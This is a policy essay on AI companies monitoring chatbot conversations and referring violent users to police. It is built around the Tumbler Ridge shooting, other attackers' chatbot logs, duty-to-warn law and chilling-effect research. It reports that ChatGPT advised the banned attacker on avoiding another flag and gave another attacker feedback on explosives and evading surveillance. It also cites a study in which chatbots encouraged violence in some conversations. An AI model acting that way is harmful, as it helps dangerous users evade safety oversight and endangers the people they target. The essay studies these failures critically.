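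For seven months the public knew very little about what either account contained. In September 2026 Mark Follman, an editor at Mother Jones, published an article based on large parts of the chat history. According to Vennavally-Rao's (2026) summary in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, the accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, violent images and talk of becoming notorious. On the second account she reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban, and its reply included advice on avoiding another flag. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about what time of day school shootings happen.

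The magazine does not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, and the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. Vennavally-Rao also attributes most of the material to the two accounts together, so it is hard to tell how much of it OpenAI's reviewers had available in June 2025, which matters a great deal for judging their decision. A commentary, the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), had made the stronger claim in March that OpenAI admitted the attacker had been discussing the attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary's letter contains no such admission.

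O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

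It is still unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine them "several months ago", which suggests a date before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI already had a standard under which it would have reported the attacker, but had not applied it to the account in its records.

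In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the previous year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The request was sensible because whenever a company loosens its criteria for referral, some people it has already investigated will now qualify, and finding them takes little extra work.

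### What a referral would have added

One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings, as British Columbia claims, but it is much harder to establish whether a call would probably have done so.

The police already knew the attacker. In 2023 officers went to her home after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they also confiscated guns from the house, but the guns were later returned. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the police knew she was writing about shootings.

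OpenAI's reviewers could read the scenarios, but they had no obvious way of learning about the fire, the hospital treatment or the guns. Each set of facts makes the other more alarming, so this is close to the strongest case for a referral.

But the reviewers could not have known that this was the best case, because a company has to decide whether to call the police before it can find out what the police know. That is a reason to set the threshold for reporting lower than the chats alone would justify, although doing so also means reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone.

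To prevent the attack, a report in June 2025 would have had to change what happened over the next eight months. Officers might have interviewed her, arranged a psychiatric assessment or looked again at the guns in the house. The guns they had once confiscated were not the ones she used. The coroner's inquest will examine how she got those, along with the role of AI and the availability of mental health care in remote areas, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). If the guns she used were in the house in June, a search might have found them. If she got them later, the police would have needed to keep paying attention to her well after the first visit, and the El Paso and Southport cases give little reason to expect that they would have.

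The second account may have been the bigger missed opportunity. If Follman's description is right, she kept using it until the day of the attack, so the police could have learned from it what she was thinking much closer to the time. They might have had weeks to act on her earlier questions, though hours at most for any she typed that day. OpenAI has declined to say whether its systems ever flagged this account.

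Banning a user without a referral stops the chatbot from helping them, at least on that account. But it also warns them that someone has noticed, removes the company's best way of seeing what they do next, and informs nobody who could step in. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often get around bans and carry on. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought that OpenAI had been trying to limit its own risk. The school that expelled a 14-year-old for bringing in a machete made a similar mistake.

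### What other attackers typed

Chatbot logs have surfaced after a few other attacks. In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on evading surveillance. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The man accused of the shooting had written to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens legally to school shooters and asked when the student union would be busiest. About three minutes before the first shots, he asked how to operate his gun. OpenAI did not find an account it believed to be his until after it learned of the attack. It then gave the information to the police.

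Only the questions before the last one came early enough to help anyone, and a harmless student might ask any one of them. They are worrying only in combination, which software that judges one message at a time will miss. OpenAI stated in April 2026 that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that build up over a long conversation. That might help in a case like this one, but OpenAI has published no test results showing how much.

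A boy who stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Finland in May 2025 revealed far more. Over nearly four months, he made hundreds of queries about stabbing tactics, concealing evidence and mass killings, according to court documents reported by CNN. A reviewer who saw those queries together would have had plenty of evidence and time to act.

These cases have the same flaw as the studies that include only attackers. The logs became public because an attack followed, and nobody has published a comparable set from users who asked similar questions and did nothing. A handful of cases also can't show what share of attackers now confide in a chatbot. Threat assessors told Mother Jones that they are seeing more dangerous cases involving chatbots, including products other than ChatGPT. Their accounts deserve attention, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports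 that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so chatbot use would be rising among dangerous people even if it had no connection with violence.

### Is a chatbot a third party?

Leakage, by definition, reaches a third party, and a chatbot does not clearly count as one. It replies, often like a confidant, and the company's staff may read the conversation. But a user who thinks nobody is reading may treat it as a diary.

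Meloy and O'Toole's scheme already counts diaries as leakage, so it makes little difference whether messages to a chatbot get that label. For detection, it matters more whether anyone can read the words in time. If Eric Harris had typed his private writings into ChatGPT, a company could in principle have read them before the Columbine shooting, so some material that used to be useless as a warning may now be usable.

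How users see the chatbot affects which findings apply to chatbots. Peterson and colleagues found that 46.5% of shooters told other people of their intent, and their "cry for help" explanation depends on the shooter partly wanting someone to intervene. A user who treats the chatbot as a private notebook may not want that. The rate for chatbots could be higher, because people will type things they would be ashamed to say, or lower, because many attackers never feel the need to write anything down.

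Chatbots might also reduce the warnings that other people get. A man who would once have told his brother about his plan may tell ChatGPT instead. His brother could have called the police, hidden the gun or talked him out of it, whereas the company may only close his account. Other users can at least see and report social media posts, but almost nobody except the company can see a ChatGPT conversation.

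Much of what the attackers typed was research, such as asking when a building is busiest. Threat assessors class this as pathway behaviour rather than leakage. In the earlier comparisons, pathway behaviour distinguished violent groups more consistently than leakage did. A chatbot that people use for planning may therefore capture a more useful sign than the leakage that friends and relatives usually hear. However, a single research question looks much more ordinary than a threat.

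In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT interactions. There are good reasons for this policy, since a visit from armed officers can make a suicidal crisis worse. But suicidal and violent thoughts often occur in the same person, so a reviewer who reads a suicidal user's messages also has to consider whether anyone else is in danger. If someone else might be, OpenAI's policy on self-harm could weigh against calling the police while its policy on threats to others weighs in favor.

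### Referrals so far

In a post on 30 October titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company did not disclose which countries the cases came from, how many involved a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest or whether the number was rising.

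At that pace OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year, or fewer than one for every million weekly users. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, only about 20 of them would be future mass attackers. Some of the others would also be real threats, because OpenAI also refers people who threaten a relative or neighbour.

The company's other figures are more exact. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, as American law requires. It also received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments, but these don't show how often OpenAI approaches the police itself.

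OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim about violent plots. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The police accused him of discussing, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt.

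If he spent 54 days in custody, he was arrested around 20 June. OpenAI's referral must have come before then, so its main example of success is not one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter.

His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because a chatbot's reply can influence what the user writes next, and a message that looks like a plan on its own may be an answer to a question or part of a story. Courts, and police deciding whether to force entry, need both sides of the conversation to judge what the user meant.

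The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Anthropic's reports, like OpenAI's, have had consequences. Police in Florida arrested a woman in September 2026 after a report from the company. An arrest shows that the police took a report seriously, but whether the person would have attacked is as uncertain as it is for foiled plotters.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and then one every six months. It has promised "relevant data", but Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. A count of referrals would be less useful than figures on how many of the people referred were already known to the police, how many had a weapon and how many the police considered harmless.

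OpenAI could also estimate how many attackers it misses. After the attacks at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University, its staff looked for the attackers' accounts and found them. If they did this after every mass attack, they could count how many attackers had used ChatGPT, how many of those its software had flagged, and what the reviewers had decided. Within a few years, this would give a rough figure for sensitivity, which could replace the 23% assumed in the worked example.

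The October post also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may suspend an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This change may affect what the company sees. Since July, parents who have linked their account to their child's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. These alerts make a ban more useful because they reach someone who knows the child and can look in the child's bedroom. They will fail when the parents already know and keep quiet, as in Southport.

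### Should companies have to report?

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge attack are suing to establish that OpenAI had a duty to call the police. Families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia announced its own suit in July and filed it later in September. All the suits are in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and where, the province's attorney general argues, the company made its decision.

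OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. This argument is about where to hold the trial, but it may also point to a defence that other institutions had their own chances to prevent the attack.

California already imposes a comparable duty on psychotherapists. Since the *Tarasoff* case of the 1970s, therapists have had to take reasonable steps to protect any identifiable person a patient seriously threatens. The analogy with OpenAI is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient, can ask further questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the text. There is also no public evidence that the attacker named a victim in the account they read.

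Legislators could also create a legal duty for AI companies. After the attack, Canadian ministers warned OpenAI that they would regulate AI companies if it did not change its practices, and began discussing whether to bring chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act, a proposed internet safety law. Owen and Hayes, of McGill University, urged them to do so. Their plan would require companies to assess risks, publish plans to reduce them and answer to an independent regulator. But according to a summary by the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, they warned against starting with a duty to report users, because it would threaten privacy and constitutional rights.

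Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that holding companies liable for failing to report private conversations would encourage them to watch their users more closely. He also argued that the Online Harms Act is poorly suited to regulating chatbots, because applying it to them would mean removing privacy safeguards that the government had added after an outcry over an earlier version. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them.

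Anyone who would let a company read and report chats but not emails needs to explain the difference. One possible answer is that a chatbot takes part in the conversation and may be helping with the plan, so its maker has a responsibility that an email provider lacks. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, takes a similar view. He told Mother Jones that companies should be liable when their products encourage harm. But he is wary of referrals to the police, because monitoring produces many false alarms and the police have often mishandled the reports they get.

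OpenAI has raised the related concern that needless police visits distress users and their families. The harm is real, though the company has an obvious interest in pointing it out. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and abuse, and advocates quoted by The Logic (2026) fear that efforts to prevent another attack could expose these conversations. Some users would then say less or move to another service.

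The argument for a legal duty to report depends heavily on the threshold. A duty to report only specific, imminent plans would be fairly easy to defend, since few harmless people describe such plans. But it would largely repeat what OpenAI already claims to do, and by the company's own reading it would not have covered the account it banned in June 2025, the case that prompted the demand for a duty to report. A law that was sure to cover that account would have to require reports about people who describe violence without an evident plan. That would be harder to justify, because there are far more of them.

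Punishing companies for missed attackers but not for needless reports would encourage them to send the police anything doubtful, as banks do with suspicious payments. If liability depended on what a company's staff had read, the company could protect itself by having them read less. Companies already keep staff from seeing many conversations on workplace plans for commercial reasons, and a badly drafted law would give them a legal reason to do the same for everyone else.

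A duty to report also requires someone suitable to receive the reports. Police officers who receive a chat transcript may have no crime to investigate and no training in judging whether a fantasy is turning into a plan. A threat assessment team could check the user's history, speak to relatives and find out about weapons before anyone visited the user. But to avoid repeating Southport, the team would need clear responsibility for people who are fixated on violence but have no ideology.

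## Does known monitoring drive the warning signs away?

An AI company can spot warning signs only while people keep typing them. Users learn from arrests like the one in Florida that staff may read their conversations, and their reaction probably depends on why they disclosed violent thoughts. If they were crying for help, as Peterson and colleagues think many shooters are, they have no reason to stop. If they were careless about who could see what they wrote, they will probably stop or go somewhere else.

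The first prediction may fail because a person can want help and still dread the police or a locked ward. He may go on talking only if he expects a gentle response.

A company could prominently warn a random half of its chatbot's users that staff may read violent messages and call the police, then compare what the two halves write. This experiment could not directly measure the effect on attackers, because there is about one mass attacker per nine million people a year, so a trial with ten million users would include about one a year. Companies could also compare attackers' accounts from before and after monitoring became widely known. If the cry-for-help explanation is right, attackers who were suicidal or had been in counselling should disclose as much as before, while other attackers should disclose less. No company appears to have published either comparison.

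The years after the Columbine shooting of 1999 provide a rough test, because American schools and police began taking threats more seriously. Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was no less common among later shooters. This slightly favours the first prediction, although fuller news coverage after 1999 could hide a real decline.

### When therapists must warn

Psychotherapy is a closer comparison. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told a psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had turned him down. The psychologist had him detained, but a supervisor let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court established the duty to protect described earlier. People often misread this as a duty to warn, according to *Back to the Past in California*, but a therapist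 could also meet it in other ways, such as by hospitalizing the patient.

Most other states then adopted their own rules at different times. Many required therapists to act on a serious threat, while eleven only allowed them to break confidentiality. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used these differences to estimate how the laws affected homicide. An earlier version in Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), describes the method in detail. It compares each state's homicide rate before and after its law, using data from 1981 to 2003, and adjusts for national changes, each state's trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending, cocaine and suicide.

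Edwards found that laws requiring a warning raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year. In the earlier version, laws that only permitted a warning had no clear effect. When Edwards left out killings by strangers, the estimated increase was about seven percentage points larger, which fits the theory, since patients mostly threaten people they know. The laws had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime.

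Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts or avoided treatment, or therapists may have turned risky patients away. We can't tell from homicide rates which of these happened. Edwards cites a survey by Wise (1978) in which a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a later survey by Rosenhan and colleagues (1993), 60% of therapists thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But therapists had an interest in overturning a ruling that exposed them to lawsuits, and Edwards acknowledges that this may have biased their answers.

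The estimated 5% rise in homicides is surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British finding that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by these patients would have had to rise by half to produce that increase. Edwards notes that the laws could also have led some people to avoid treatment, and killings by those people would not be counted in the 10%.

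Crack cocaine could also have distorted the estimate, because more than 20 states adopted their rules between 1985 and 1991, when crack was contributing to murders in many cities. Edwards had no good measure of crack use and had to combine drug deaths for some years with federal cocaine arrests for others. He also compared states that passed a law later with states that already had one, among others, which can distort the result if a law's effect grows over time. The estimate may have been sensitive to such choices, since a blog post about a 2010 draft, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), gave nearly double the final figure in its headline.

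If Edwards is right, the finding is stronger evidence against a legal duty to report than against the voluntary referrals that AI companies make now, which resemble the permissive laws. But the estimate for those laws was too imprecise to rule out similar harm.

### Reading about terrorism after 2013

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting phone records and data from internet companies. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then became warier of reading about terrorism. It tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

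Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the revelations. Penney also fitted trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, leaving out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. Views of the other 47 articles immediately fell by just under 25%, and their trend changed from rising to falling. Some of the drop was unrelated to terrorism, since traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% that month, which leaves a fall of roughly 10%.

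Views fell less for articles on less sensitive subjects. For the 30 terrorism articles that raters considered most sensitive, views fell by about 25% after a statistical correction, compared with 7% for articles about domestic security agencies. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, hardly changed. The evidence is fairly good for an immediate effect but weaker for a lasting one, because the trend did not change significantly when Penney included the Hamas article.

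Other researchers whom Penney cites found smaller or shorter effects. Marthews and Tucker measured a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Preibusch found that Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor changed immediately but soon went back to normal. People seem to react more strongly when they fear punishment. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites research that found Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted or restricted their accounts and removed old posts after the new national security law.

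Nearly all of Penney's readers were presumably harmless, so the study can't show whether attackers grew more careful. The effect on detection depends on whether attackers or harmless people stop showing warning signs faster. In the earlier worked example, a chatbot's software flagged 25 future attackers and 100,000 other people a year. The table shows how two invented reactions to monitoring would change those numbers.

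| Who stops typing such things | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Real attackers among flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Half of attackers, a tenth of others | about 12 | 90,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| A tenth of attackers, half of others | about 22 | 50,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

In the last case, monitoring would make a flag more informative, because the people who gave up dark jokes and idle curiosity would mostly be harmless. But it would do so by making tens of thousands of innocent people watch what they say.

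### What people tell chatbots

Most users don't yet seem to know that others can read their chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults and found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Only 25% of respondents realised that the police can obtain chats with a subpoena. DuckDuckGo sells a private chatbot service, so it benefits from such findings. Still, if the 25% figure is roughly right, the chat logs that have surfaced after attacks were written when few people expected anyone to read them, so they may be a poor guide to what attackers will type once more people know.

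No published experiment appears to have tested what people tell a chatbot when they know that the company's staff may read their messages. The closest recent evidence concerns other observers. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who shared a chatbot account. Some avoided certain topics, toned down intimate messages or took them elsewhere because someone else on the account might look. Some were more self-conscious with friends and siblings than with strangers, so an anonymous reviewer might inhibit people less than a flatmate does, unless they fear that the reviewer could have them arrested.

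In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants became more cautious after a privacy panel made them notice what they were sharing. They were thinking about personal data in ordinary tasks such as writing emails, so the result is only loosely relevant to confessions of violence.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how people in distress feel about being passed on to someone else. It surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 21% said they had turned to AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that if they were hospitalized, nobody would be there to watch their husband with Alzheimer's.

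The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Varadarajan and colleagues scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handover to a human over more conversation with the chatbot. The average score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and 0.54 among those with such thoughts. Among those with at least two signs of high risk it was 0.07, which is almost no preference.

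This weakens the first prediction. Many of these people were seeking help, and most were already receiving professional care, but that did not mean they wanted the chatbot to alert someone. The survey was about suicide, and someone with violent thoughts has more to fear, including arrest and losing his guns.

### Going elsewhere

Some attackers think about surveillance. The U.S. Secret Service mentions one who researched whether Google searches are monitored, whether gun shops report suspicious behaviour and whether anyone reports unusual credit card spending. The published account doesn't say whether he then changed what he typed. He was one attacker among 180, but others may have had the same worry, since the researchers found details of specific preparations for only 53 of the 173 attacks and a worry about being watched often leaves no trace.

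The Tumbler Ridge attacker, by contrast, reportedly went on discussing violence with ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her, so being caught does not stop everyone. The prospect of later punishment may matter little to some attackers. In 33 of the 173 attacks in the Secret Service study, the attackers had indicated they did not expect to survive. But they would still have had a reason to hide a plan from anyone who could stop it.

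People who want to avoid being watched can download a freely available AI model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. The best of these models trail the best commercial ones by some months. That gap is unlikely to deter someone planning a shooting, who needs little technical help. It matters more to someone who needs the most capable system, but only for a while, since downloadable models will probably match today's monitored models later.

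Monitoring can still catch attackers who are impulsive, disorganised or unaware of the alternatives, as many are. But a company that sees fewer violent conversations after publicising its referrals can't tell whether users have calmed down, gone quiet or moved to another model. To find out which systems later attackers had used, it would need police help to check their devices.

### The cost of silence

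Monitoring could cause deaths if it silences people who would otherwise have got help. Edwards estimates that the mandatory laws led to 0.4 extra homicides per 100,000 people, which would be about 1,300 a year across the United States. The mass attacks in the Secret Service study killed about 100 people a year. So if monitoring chatbots had even a tenth of the laws' estimated effect, it would cause more deaths than preventing all of those attacks would avert.

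The comparison understates the benefit of monitoring, because referrals can also prevent ordinary murders, such as those of relatives and former partners. It also rests on the doubtful assumption that talking to a chatbot does as much good as seeing a therapist. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 82 messages in which users discussed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in either 17% or 33% (the paper gives both figures). The logs came from people caught up in delusions with a chatbot, so typical conversations are probably much safer. But saying less to the chatbot might not harm users like these.

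A chatbot can also steer a user towards help without anyone reporting them. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. More than half of those surveyed had never tried a helpline, but many took a constructive step, such as talking to a friend, after using the chatbot. The researchers recommend designing chatbots to help users connect with other people.

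The kind of support a chatbot suggests seems to matter. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support and the user contacting a professional. Users had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted when the chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer. This may be partly because people with good friends mention them, which prompts the suggestion. Advice that suits a suicidal user could also be dangerous for a violent one. In the crisis survey, 40% of respondents had turned to AI after a distressing event involving another person, often someone they would normally have gone to for support. A chatbot should therefore check that an angry man doesn't want to hurt his wife before suggesting that he talk to her.

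Steering can't replace referral to the police when someone has a weapon and has set a date, but it could handle most of the less serious cases, so that only the few that seem urgent go to the police. Users would then have less to fear from speaking, provided they knew which cases the company would report. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants rated openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot, ahead of warmth. Yet some of them had used chatbots that promised confidentiality. Such a promise may bring more disclosures for a time, but users who learn from a news report that it was false will have good reason to distrust any later offer of help.

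## Which mass attackers gave no usable warning?

The U.S. Secret Service studied 180 attackers and, for 44 of them (24%), found neither concerning communications nor anyone who had been worried about the attacker. Peterson and colleagues found no leakage by 91 of the 170 shooters they studied (54%). This share is larger because they counted only stated intent to do harm as leakage.

Both figures cover only what researchers could find in public sources, which can be incomplete. The Secret Service could not establish whether 85 of the 180 attackers had a job. Such sources could easily also omit a remark an attacker made to a relative about the plan.

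Hindsight can also make ordinary changes look like warnings. According to the Secret Service, all 180 attackers had worried someone, made a concerning communication, changed their behaviour or openly planned the attack. But the changes it counted include growing a beard, gaining weight and dyeing one's hair. Five attackers had changed for the better, for example by becoming nicer or getting higher grades. If both decline and improvement count, almost anyone would show a sign within a few years.

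### Four kinds of silence

Some attackers probably gave no sign that anyone could have noticed. In March 2020 a 19-year-old reportedly followed an Asian family into a superstore, asked an employee where to find the utensils and attacked the family with two knives, apparently taken from the shelves. Four people were injured. He told investigators he thought the family were Chinese and spreading the coronavirus. In its account, the Secret Service mentions no earlier threat or preparation, and he may have formed the plan within minutes.

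Sometimes only one person or a very small group can see a warning sign. Doctors knew that the Germanwings co-pilot who crashed his plane in 2015 was seriously ill, but his airline did not.

Other signs are too ordinary to act on. Before a rideshare driver killed six people in February 2016, his neighbours had noticed that he was increasingly afraid of burglars. He put up a fence and bought another gun, as many frightened householders do. He had also once fired warning shots, which was more serious but seemed to come from the same fear.

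Some attackers hide the signs on purpose. A 16-year-old who stabbed four students at his school in November 2016 had concealed his depression from his parents, though he later complained that nobody had noticed. Forty of the attackers the Secret Service studied left journals, videos or notes that nobody else had seen before the attack. The best-documented case of secrecy is the Las Vegas shooting of 2017.

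### Las Vegas, 2017

On 1 October 2017 Stephen Paddock, a 64-year-old former accountant and property investor, fired more than 1,000 rounds from the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel into a crowd at a country music festival. In about eleven minutes he killed 58 people and wounded more than 400 with bullets or shrapnel. He shot himself before the police reached his room.

Paddock had no arrest record. The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department's *LVMPD Criminal Investigative Report of the 1 October Mass Casualty Shooting* (2018) lists only traffic citations. After the attack, investigators found several hundred images of child sexual abuse on one of his laptops, so he had probably committed a serious crime that nobody had detected.

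He had bought guns occasionally since 1982, but he bought more than 40, mostly rifles, in the last year of his life. He spent almost $95,000 on guns and related equipment. Over two years his bank balances fell from about $2.1 million to $530,000, with more than $600,000 going to casinos.

His girlfriend saw more of the preparation than anyone. She went with him to gun shops, set up targets for him and helped him pack loaded magazines into suitcases. When she asked why he had so much ammunition, he said that one gun could use a lot and that ammunition was cheaper in bulk. She thought the guns were a hobby, which was reasonable because he had taken up flying and scuba diving with the same intensity.

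In early September the couple stayed at the Mandalay Bay, where she watched him move from window to window, looking at the festival site from different angles. He then booked her a trip to the Philippines and wired her $150,000 to buy a house there. She worried that he was planning to leave her.

Paddock's doctor found him odd and unemotional and thought he might have bipolar disorder, but Paddock would not discuss it and refused antidepressants. The doctor last saw him around October 2016, when Paddock was only beginning to buy guns rapidly.

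An FBI panel of specialists in threat assessment, psychiatry and other fields studied the Las Vegas attack for nearly a year. *Key Findings of the Behavioral Analysis Unit’s Las Vegas Review Panel* reports that investigators found no manifesto, video or suicide note, and no evidence that the attacker had told anyone of his plan. The panel also found no ideology and no grievance against the hotel, the festival or the victims. Looking for extremist views or grudges would therefore not have identified him.

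The panel concluded that there was "no single or clear motivating factor" for the Las Vegas shooting. It thought the gunman wanted to die because his health and finances were declining, and that he also wanted notoriety, partly because his father had been a bank robber on the FBI's most-wanted list. The panel inferred these motives after his death, and he had kept his thoughts private all his life. The police could not explain the attack either, according to PBS's *7 takeaways from the final police report on the Las Vegas shooting*.

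The two investigations described the warning signs differently. KSL reported that investigators from the police found Paddock had grown unstable and distant but had done nothing that would have led someone to call the police. The FBI panel wrote that other people had observed "concerning behaviors" but had not seen them as preparation for an attack. Paddock is an obvious example of an attacker who gave no usable warning, but by the panel's description he could count among the three-quarters of attackers who gave some warning.

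### What an AI company could have seen

Paddock's searches in 2017, before ChatGPT existed, suggest what he might have asked it. In May he looked up the biggest open-air concert venues in the United States and how crowded Santa Monica beach gets. On 4 and 5 September he searched for flats to rent in Las Vegas and for attendance at two music festivals. He rented three flats overlooking one of the festivals, Life Is Beautiful, held a week before the attack. On 15 September he searched for the Las Vegas SWAT team, rifle ballistics and whether the police use explosives.

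Alongside searches that look like planning in hindsight, the Las Vegas shooter's laptops held searches for "biggest bear", a children's museum and a drag-racing schedule. The Los Angeles Times' *Las Vegas shooter researched La Jolla, Santa Monica, San Diego* (2018) says it is unclear whether he considered the places he looked up in May as targets. Until mid-September, his behavior was consistent with planning a summer of concerts.

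The questions about police tactics were more unusual, especially so soon after the ones about crowds. Software that considered a user's whole history might have flagged the combination. A reviewer would then have had to decide whether to report someone who had threatened nobody and mentioned no plan. The reviewer would almost certainly not have done so under OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "imminent and credible".

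A single company might not have seen the combination, because Paddock looked up the festival he attacked on Bing and the SWAT team on Google. He also did some of his research in a private browsing window. Three days before the attack, he searched for how to find the hard drive in a laptop. Police later found a laptop in his suite with its drive missing, and nobody knows what was on the drive.

A chatbot company would not have known about his most revealing acts unless he described them. Gun shops had records of his purchases, hotel porters carried his suitcases and his girlfriend saw him at the windows. But he also calculated distance and bullet drop by hand, which someone today might ask a chatbot to do. Hunters and target shooters make the same calculations, so the request would be alarming only if it mentioned the hotel or the crowd.

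Paddock's child abuse images may have offered a better chance of detecting him. If he had uploaded one to an American service that checks for known images, the company would have had to report it, and the police might have had grounds to search his home, where they would have found an arsenal. The police report does not establish that he uploaded any. Even a search might not have been enough, since police who investigated another attacker in the Secret Service study for child pornography confiscated his guns but later returned them.

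### Germanwings, 2015

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps. He killed himself and the other 149 people on board.

French air accident investigators traced his medical history in their final report the following year. The airline knew that he had suffered from depression during his training in 2008 and 2009. He became ill again in late 2014 and saw several doctors, but hid the relapse from the airline. Two weeks before the crash, one doctor suspected psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of the doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities.

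German law made it a crime for doctors to break confidentiality, except to avert imminent danger. The investigators noted that the rules did not define "imminent", and AI companies now have similar trouble with the word. The doctors knew the co-pilot was ill, but nothing in the published findings suggests they knew of a plan. Most people with depression or psychosis never attack anyone, so his diagnosis was a matter of public safety because of his job.

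A doctor could conclude that this patient should not fly without predicting mass murder. A call to the airline would have grounded him, a much simpler remedy than any available for a man like Paddock. But the investigators also recognised that pilots hide illness because they fear losing their licences and income. A strict duty to report could keep some of them from seeing a doctor, as critics of the *Tarasoff* laws would expect.

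The co-pilot's tablet contained a more specific warning. German prosecutors said that in his last days he had searched for ways to kill himself and for information about cockpit door security. If he had asked a chatbot about both, the company would have had strong reason for concern, especially if it knew he was a pilot. But if it treated the conversation only as a suicide risk, it might have offered him a helpline and told nobody.

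### "Clean skins" and the Nashville bomber

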